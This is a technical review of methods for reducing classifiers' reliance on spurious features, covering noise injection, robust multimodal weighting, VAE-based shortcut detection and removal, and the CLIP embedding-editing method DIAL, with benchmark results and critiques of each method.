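FANoise gains 1.02 points over no noise but only 0.15 over equal noise. With a single random seed, a difference of 0.15 could easily be chance, and the more strongly adapted noise did worse than equal noise. The score without noise appears to come from a published model that other researchers trained, so differences in training may account for part of the 1.02-point gain. But in a smaller experiment, equal noise on the embeddings raised the score from 46.99 to 48.73. So noise probably helps, but there is only weak evidence that adapting it helps further.

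Across five model configurations, FANoise raised the overall score by an average of 2.04 points. The average gain was 2.8 points on the 20 datasets that also supplied training data and 1.1 on the 16 that did not. One model, Phi-3.5-V, got slightly worse on those 16. If the noise mainly removed features that fail to carry over to new data, we would expect the larger gain on the unfamiliar datasets. The results are only weak evidence against that explanation, because MMEB does not identify the spurious features in its data and Li and colleagues did not look for any, unlike researchers who remove a named feature from image-text embeddings.

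### The gradient argument

Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to a change in the gradient, which determines how training moves each embedding. Let $p_{li}$ be the probability that the model assigns to answer $i$ for query $l$, and let $\bar{k}_l = \sum_i p_{li} k_i$ be the average answer under these probabilities. If every coordinate of the answers receives noise of variance $\delta^2$, they find an average gradient of

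$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\left(k_l - \bar{k}_l - \frac{\delta^2}{\tau}\, q_l\right)$$

The last term is the effect of the noise. If $\bar{k}_l$ points roughly the same way as $q_l$, the term works like extra weight on $\bar{k}_l$, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model pushes the query away from wrong answers more strongly.

The term cannot have this effect, however. It points along $q_l$, whose length is fixed at 1, and pushing a vector along its own direction does not turn it. The derivation also leaves out a term that does matter. Noise changes the probabilities themselves, and a full second-order expansion gives an average change of

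$$\frac{\delta^2}{\tau^2}\, p_{li}\left(\sum_j p_{lj}^2 - p_{li}\right)$$

This shifts probability from the leading answer to weaker ones, as Li and colleagues say, but the effect is small. With equal noise at their settings and $d = 1536$, the factor $\delta^2/\tau^2$ is about 0.016. If the model gives the right answer 90% and a single wrong one 10%, the noise raises the wrong one to about 10.1%. The benefit may instead come from reducing overfitting, which Li and colleagues also suggest.

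Putting more weight on wrong answers would reduce reliance on a background only if some of those answers shared the query's background, because the background would then not help in picking the right one. Whether any do depends on which examples are in the batch, and noise does not change that.

### Reweighting damaged video and sound

*RobustA* trains its system on clean videos and handles corruption only at test time. The training labels indicate only whether a video contains an anomalous event, such as violence. Pretrained networks extract visual and audio features, and a learned projection brings the audio features to the same length as the visual ones. A single detector then learns to score either modality on its own.

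To estimate corruption, the system fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the features of the clean training videos. For a test video, it computes the negative log-likelihood $\ell$ of each modality's features, which is high when they look unlike the training data. The weight of that modality is

$$\lambda = \frac{0.5}{1 + \exp(c\,[\ell + x_0])}$$

where $c$ and $x_0$ are constants that set the slope and position of the curve. The system rescales the two weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the two anomaly scores. A missing modality gets a weight of zero.

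The researchers applied eight kinds of damage to the picture and eight to the sound of the test videos in XD-Violence, an existing dataset. The baseline is XDVioDet, a detector that joins the features of both modalities before scoring them. The table gives average precision when every test video is damaged.

| Test videos | XDVioDet | *RobustA* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.36% | 80.00% |
| Damaged picture, average of eight types | 65.61% | 72.36% |
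| Damaged sound, average of eight types | 65.94% | 68.56% |
| Picture missing | 49.50% | 67.15% |
| Sound missing | 69.10% | 72.55% |
| Bit errors in the picture, channel noise in the sound | 45.50% | 59.47% |

The new system is more robust than XDVioDet in most conditions, especially when the picture is missing, but it does worse on sound damaged by a low bitrate (65.11% against 68.31%). Adding the method to another detector, RTFM, lowered that detector's precision on damaged sound from 77.44% to 74.21%. Some of the gain over XDVioDet comes from scoring the modalities separately. In the three types of damage for which the researchers compared weightings, averaging the separate scores equally beat XDVioDet, and using the estimated weights did better still.

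Since $\ell$ measures how unusual the features are, the system might give less weight to a picture because it shows an anomaly. For example, an explosion that fills the frame with smoke might look like fog. Precision on clean videos did not fall, so this does not seem to be a serious problem on XD-Violence.

For the removal test, the researchers knew what the corruption was and measured its effect, but corruption is not a spurious feature. Suppose most violent clips in the training data have menacing music. Clean music of a familiar kind gets a low $\ell$, so the sound keeps its weight. If fog obscures the picture, the system shifts weight to the sound, so the music gains influence.

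The system also outperformed XDVioDet on UCF-Crime, which neither had trained on, with an AUROC of 68.4% against 63.3%. It may have relied less on peculiarities of the training videos. But UCF-Crime has no sound, so the system's tolerance of missing sound could also explain the gain.

### Robustness to corruption is not independence of a spurious feature

Tolerating noise is different from ignoring a spurious feature. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, describes a study of sarcasm detection in which models trained on a collection of video clips had learned to rely on canned laughter. The laughter is clear sound, so a network could cope with hiss on the soundtrack and blur in the picture and still call a line sarcastic because an audience laughs. Another network might ignore the laughter but fail when the sound gets noisy. The survey adds that objectives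 based only on mutual information cannot distinguish such an artefact from a genuine connection between modalities, a limit that the information bottleneck shares.

Testing for robustness means damaging the input and measuring how far accuracy falls, whereas testing for independence means changing only the spurious feature, for example by adding laughter to sincere lines and removing it from sarcastic ones. Blanking the sound is a poor test of either, because it removes the speaker's tone of voice along with the laughter.

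Blanking a modality is a poor substitute for damaging it. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that answer questions using text, pictures and sound. On average, damaged pictures lowered accuracy by 1.93 points more than missing pictures did, and damaged sound lowered it by 2.69 points more than missing sound. For both modalities, damage lowered accuracy more than absence in all 14 models. A network that has learned to work without a modality may therefore still make errors when that modality is damaged.

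Independence can already be tested for sarcasm, because the researchers who found the reliance on laughter also used a version of the benchmark without such shortcuts. One could train two otherwise identical networks, one with modality dropout and one without, and compare how much accuracy each loses on that version. This would show whether dropout weakens or strengthens reliance on the shortcut.

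## Autoencoders aimed at a known shortcut

Untargeted noise affects whatever varies, spurious or not, so some researchers identify the spurious feature and then act on it alone. They mostly use datasets with labels for both the spurious feature and the target, which makes the removal test much easier to apply. One of their experiments compares, in the same system, no noise, equal noise and noise aimed at the shortcut.

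### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the training images in each group: 3,486 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,069 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but every waterbird on land wrong.

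Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. In this example it is 0%. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a similar imbalance. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of about 163,000 training images show blond men.

Worst-group accuracy should rise if the classifier relies less on the shortcut. Average accuracy helps show whether the autoencoder kept the useful signal, but it can also fall because the classifier has stopped using the shortcut.

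### Finding a shortcut in a noisy code

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, look for shortcuts without removing them. The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives each latent dimension (each number in the representation) a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The decoder receives a random draw

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$$

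where $\epsilon_j$ is standard Gaussian noise, and has to rebuild the clean image. This is a form of noise injection in which the network learns how much noise to add to each dimension. Training also charges a price for precision:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_j \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

A dimension that is pure noise, with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, has no penalty. Reducing $\sigma_j$ to 0.1 adds a penalty of at least $1.8\beta$, so the network stores a feature with high precision only if that improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Storing a large background usually does. A $\beta$ above 1 also encourages the network to put separate features in separate dimensions, which makes a shortcut easier to find.

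After training, Müller and colleagues use two methods to measure how closely each dimension is tied to the label. They compare the dimension's distributions in every pair of classes and record the largest Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on the code, and add up the absolute weights it gives each dimension.

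A person then judges the highest-ranked dimensions. For each one, the program varies the dimension from its lowest to its highest value in the data, holds the others fixed, and decodes the results into a row of images. The person can also look at the real images with the most extreme values for that dimension. If the row shows a lemon getting closer to the camera, the dimension represents zoom, which is unrelated to the lemon's quality.

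| Dataset | Shortcut found | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Digit colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | Patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| ASVspoof (real and fake speech) | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon quality | Zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

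Müller and colleagues believe they were the first to report the lemon shortcut, in which close-ups tend to show bad lemons. The other five shortcuts were already known, so the judge knew what to look for, and the paper reports no trial with people who did not know about them in advance. The method still revealed the gender shortcut in CelebA, which a common alternative, heatmaps of the image regions behind a classifier's decisions, did not. The heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes.

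The rankings also show why a person is needed. A program that deleted the top-ranked dimension would have deleted something other than gender in CelebA and something other than the background in Waterbirds. In the X-rays, the dimension for the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs, so deleting it could have removed evidence of disease.

### Taking the shortcut out of the target

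In the linear case, a denoising autoencoder kept filling in the background because the clean target still contained it. Srinivasan and Seemakurthy (2024), in *Autoencoder Based Approach for the Mitigation of Spurious Correlations*, changed the target. They used YOLOv5, a standard object detector, to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, and noticed that it mistook bright patches of sunlit soil for wheat. Their remedy leaves the trained detector unchanged:

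1. Convert the photograph to grey, blur it, and mark regions with a brightness between 170 and 255, the maximum.
2. Fill the marked regions from their surroundings, using equations from fluid dynamics to continue the nearby pattern into the gap.
3. Train an autoencoder to turn the original photograph into the filled one, with smoother edges around the repairs.
4. Run the detector on the original, the filled image and the autoencoder's output, then merge the three sets of boxes.

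The data come from the Global Wheat Head Detection 2021 collection. About 4,000 training images are from Europe and Canada, and 2,000 test images are from other parts of the world. For each image, accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, false boxes and missed wheat heads. The score averages this over the test regions. These are the results at a confidence threshold of 25%:

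| Predictions merged | One set of detector weights | With additional detector weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.580 | – |
| Original and filled image | 0.582 | 0.599 |
| Original and autoencoder output | 0.580 | 0.594 |
| All three | 0.588 | 0.592 |

With one set of weights, the autoencoder's output added nothing unless the filled image was also included. Most of the two-point improvement appeared only when Srinivasan and Seemakurthy merged in predictions from additional detector weights. They report no run that merges these weights on the original photographs alone, so the gain may come from combining detectors. In their summary, they attribute the 0.599 to all the predictions combined, but in their detailed results they attribute it to the original and filled images.

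On the removal test, the spurious feature is known, but the only evidence that it lost influence is a set of example pictures. A count of false boxes on sunlit soil before and after the repair would be much stronger evidence. The effect on the useful signal is also uncertain, because wheat heads are often brighter than their surroundings and the mask may cover some of them. Merging in the original predictions helps protect against this but also brings back some of the original errors.

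### Giving the shortcut its own part of the code

In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) divide the code of a variational autoencoder into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The decoder uses both, but a classifier trained at the same time uses only $z_1$. They expect the shortcut to end up in $z_1$, because it predicts the labels well and takes little information to store. The rest of the image then has to go into $z_2$. They then discard the first classifier and train a second one on $z_2$ alone.

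The test uses coloured digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so digit shape alone cannot give more than 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images but only 10% of images in the shifted test set.

| Classifier | Colours as in training | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| On the code of a plain variational autoencoder | 89.7% | 11.4% |
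| On $z_1$ | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| On $z_2$ | 72.5% | 72.4% |

The plain variational autoencoder is a direct test of untargeted noise on a known spurious feature, and the classifier still relied almost entirely on colour. There is no matching autoencoder without noise, so we cannot tell from the table whether the noise made a small difference. A larger $\beta$, which penalises precise storage more heavily, did not help either, because it removed the digit's shape. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 lowered the $z_2$ classifier's accuracy on reversed colours from 72.4% to 62.8%, and at 100 it was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

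The split code did much better, but its best result depends on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the training images with similar codes. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) report in *Shortcut Invariance* that the advantage largely disappears with logistic regression or a small neural network. They explain that $z_2$ still contains colour on a smaller scale, which hardly affects distances between codes, but a trained classifier can multiply it back up, as in the linear case. Pal and colleagues have a competing method, but their explanation is consistent with a check by Yang and colleagues, who reversed every image's colour and found that $z_2$ changed less than $z_1$ but still changed.

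A chest X-ray experiment shows why both worst-group and average accuracy matter. The images came from two collections, one 90% negative and the other 90% positive, so an image's source predicted its diagnosis. The split code raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8% but lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 59.9%. Some of that drop may only reflect the loss of the shortcut. But 57.8% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so $z_2$ evidently contained little usable information about pneumonia. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling X-rays with a variational autoencoder.

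### Noise scaled by correlation with the label

The method that Pal and colleagues propose, SITAR, keeps the whole code and adds noise mainly to the dimensions most strongly correlated with the label $y$. For each dimension of a variational autoencoder, they compute

$$v_j = |\text{corr}(\mu_j, y)|, \qquad \bar{z}_j = z_j + \alpha \, v_j \, e_j$$

where $e_j$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy code $\bar{z}$, and to give nearly the same output for $z$ and $\bar{z}$. The decoder receives $z$, so the added noise affects reconstruction only indirectly, through joint training of the encoder and classifier. At test time the classifier receives the means without noise.

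For a classifier with a single linear output and weights $w_j$, the requirement of similar outputs adds the penalty

$$\alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \, w_j^2$$

This is the sensitivity penalty from the linear case, but with a different strength for each dimension. On coloured digits, the dimension that controlled colour had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label. The penalty for using it is about 50 times as large as the penalty for using a dimension with a correlation of 0.1.

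The ablation on coloured digits is the clearest test of noise on a labelled shortcut. With no added noise, accuracy on reversed colours was about 10%. Equal noise in every dimension did not improve it. Noise scaled by correlation raised accuracy to 65–70%, close to the 75% ceiling. For a given $\alpha$, equal noise disturbs the colour dimension more than scaled noise does, so the benefit must come from adding less noise to the dimensions that hold the digit's shape.

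This experiment does well on all four questions of the removal test. The researchers knew which feature was spurious, that feature lost influence on the output, the classifier could still use digit shape, and the controls isolate the effect of the added noise. Colour remains in the code by design, so a different classifier trained on the same code could still use colour.

The result depends on how the dataset was built. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape only 75%, which gives correlations of 0.8 and 0.5. Information about shape is spread over several dimensions, while colour is concentrated in one. If the useful signal were in a single dimension that predicted the label better than any other, that signal would receive the strongest noise. When Pal and colleagues made colour uninformative, their method scored 69.9%, modestly below the 73.8% of an ordinary classifier.

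*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Adding noise to the shortcut reverses that imbalance, while adding equal noise to all features can leave it in place.

Pal and colleagues also trained on photographs in which the spurious feature always matched the label, so every waterbird was on water. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

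| Method | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, attractiveness | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 64.2% / 27.5% | 54.4% / 15.3% | 56.8% / 23.9% |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.0% / 54.4% | 66.9% / 53.1% | 70.5% / 11.2% |
| SITAR | 81.1% / 58.9% | 63.6% / 61.0% | 57.1% / 31.0% |

Gender is the spurious feature in predicting blond hair, and smiling is the spurious feature in predicting attractiveness. On both tasks, the targeted methods raised worst-group accuracy without lowering the average. On Waterbirds, SITAR's worst-group accuracy of 31.0% is still well below random guessing, so the classifier relies on the background. Backgrounds vary in many ways and are hard to confine to a few dimensions. Chroma-VAE did even worse on Waterbirds than the ordinary classifier, and Yang and colleagues had anticipated difficulty with such backgrounds.

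SITAR reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with features from a pretrained network and a training set that included birds on mismatched backgrounds. An ordinary classifier scored 72.6%, and JTT, which gives extra weight to training images that a first model misclassified, reached 86.7% without added noise. In these photograph comparisons, the baseline is an ordinary classifier, not the same autoencoder without added noise.

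No one appears to have published worst-group accuracy for a standard denoising or masked autoencoder trained with and without corruption on Waterbirds, CelebA or coloured digits. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) argues that random masking has difficulty reaching high-level features without prior knowledge of how the underlying factors are organised, which is a theoretical reason for low expectations. That argument is about representations in general, however, and the labelled datasets needed for a direct test already exist.

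### DIAL: removing directions from image-text models

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) presents DIAL, a method that uses no noise. DIAL works on models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same embedding space. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair".

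A sparse autoencoder rebuilds these embeddings from a longer code, here eight times the length of the embedding, in which only some entries are active for any one image. Ideally each entry corresponds to one recognisable concept and has its own direction in the embedding space. DIAL uses a sparse autoencoder that has already been trained, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Classify every image with CLIP and compute the average embedding of each predicted class. Flag images that lie closer to another class's average or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different prediction.
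2. Use text prompts to divide the images into those with a named spurious attribute, such as "male", and those without it. Score each entry of the code by how much more active it is in the first set, multiplied by the similarity between its direction and the attribute's text embedding.
3. Keep the highest-scoring directions, up to a chosen share of the total score.
4. In the flagged images only, remove part of the embedding that lies along those directions.

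If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions and $\hat{e}$ is the rebuilt embedding, the last step is

$$\hat{e}_{\text{clean}} = \hat{e} - \lambda \, Q Q^\top \hat{e}$$

The strength $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A search chooses the settings that make the flagged images about equally similar to the opposing descriptions, such as "male" and "female", so it needs no labels. A variant called DIAL+ does not need the attribute's name. It selects the code entries whose removal most often changes CLIP's prediction for the flagged images.

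The table gives average and worst-group accuracy. The CelebA and Waterbirds results are for a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14).

| Benchmark | Original model | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 81.2% / 73.4% | 86.9% / 85.2% | 86.5% / 85.2% |
| Waterbirds | 83.7% / 31.9% | 82.6% / 68.7% | 82.3% / 69.2% |
| FMOW (satellite images) | 26.0% / 18.1% | 26.1% / 19.9% | 26.2% / 19.2% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 70.2% / 42.2% | 70.7% / 68.4% | 68.9% / 65.5% |
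| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 61.8% / 44.8% | 61.1% / 48.3% | 61.1% / 48.3% |

On Waterbirds, DIAL more than doubled worst-group accuracy while average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, so it kept most of the useful signal. The improvement on ISIC is also large. The COVID-19 result is weak evidence, because the figures are consistent with DIAL classifying one more image correctly in a worst group of 29.

The Waterbirds result depends heavily on the model. With a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/32), worst-group accuracy rose only from 41.4% to 52.8%, and DIAL+ reached 42.3%. Ideal Words, an existing method that adjusts the text prompts instead, reached 60.3%. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that "land background" and "water background" cover too many different scenes for a short description to capture.

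The results also depend on the quality of the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers trained one on only the roughly 4,600 Waterbirds training images, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose only to 49.3%. The reconstruction had evidently lost information about the birds. Passing embeddings through the sparse autoencoder without removing anything would separate this loss from the effect of removing directions, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

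With the larger model on Waterbirds, DIAL+ reached 69.2% worst-group accuracy when it changed only the images flagged as affected, but 51.6% when it changed every image. Removing a direction can also damage useful features close to it, so leaving the unflagged images unchanged limits the harm.

DIAL reduces a shortcut's influence without fully erasing the feature. On CelebA, $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.6, which leaves 40% to 50% of the unwanted component in the flagged images. On Waterbirds, 10% remains. CLIP's text prompts are fixed, so they cannot give the remaining component more weight, but a classifier trained on the cleaned embeddings might. Testing such a classifier would show whether the feature can still be recovered, which is what the removal test checks.

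### What the methods need to know in advance

Each method needs some information about the shortcut from a person, an assumption about the data, or both.

| Method | What a person supplies | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Labels, and a judgement on each candidate | One dimension shows the shortcut clearly |
| Srinivasan and Seemakurthy | The brightness range of false detections | Few real wheat heads are that bright |
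| Chroma-VAE | Labels, and the size of each part of the code | The shortcut takes less information to store than the useful signal |
| SITAR | Labels | Shortcut dimensions correlate more strongly with the label than useful ones do |
| DIAL | Names of the classes and spurious attributes | A short text description captures the shortcut |
| DIAL+ | Names of the classes | Features that often change predictions for atypical images are spurious |

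Chroma-VAE, SITAR and DIAL+ do not need anyone to specify the shortcut, but they fail if their assumptions about it are false. In the Waterbirds experiment where every training bird was on its matching background, the labels for classifying backgrounds would have been identical to the labels for classifying birds, so SITAR would have put the same noise on the same dimensions for either task.
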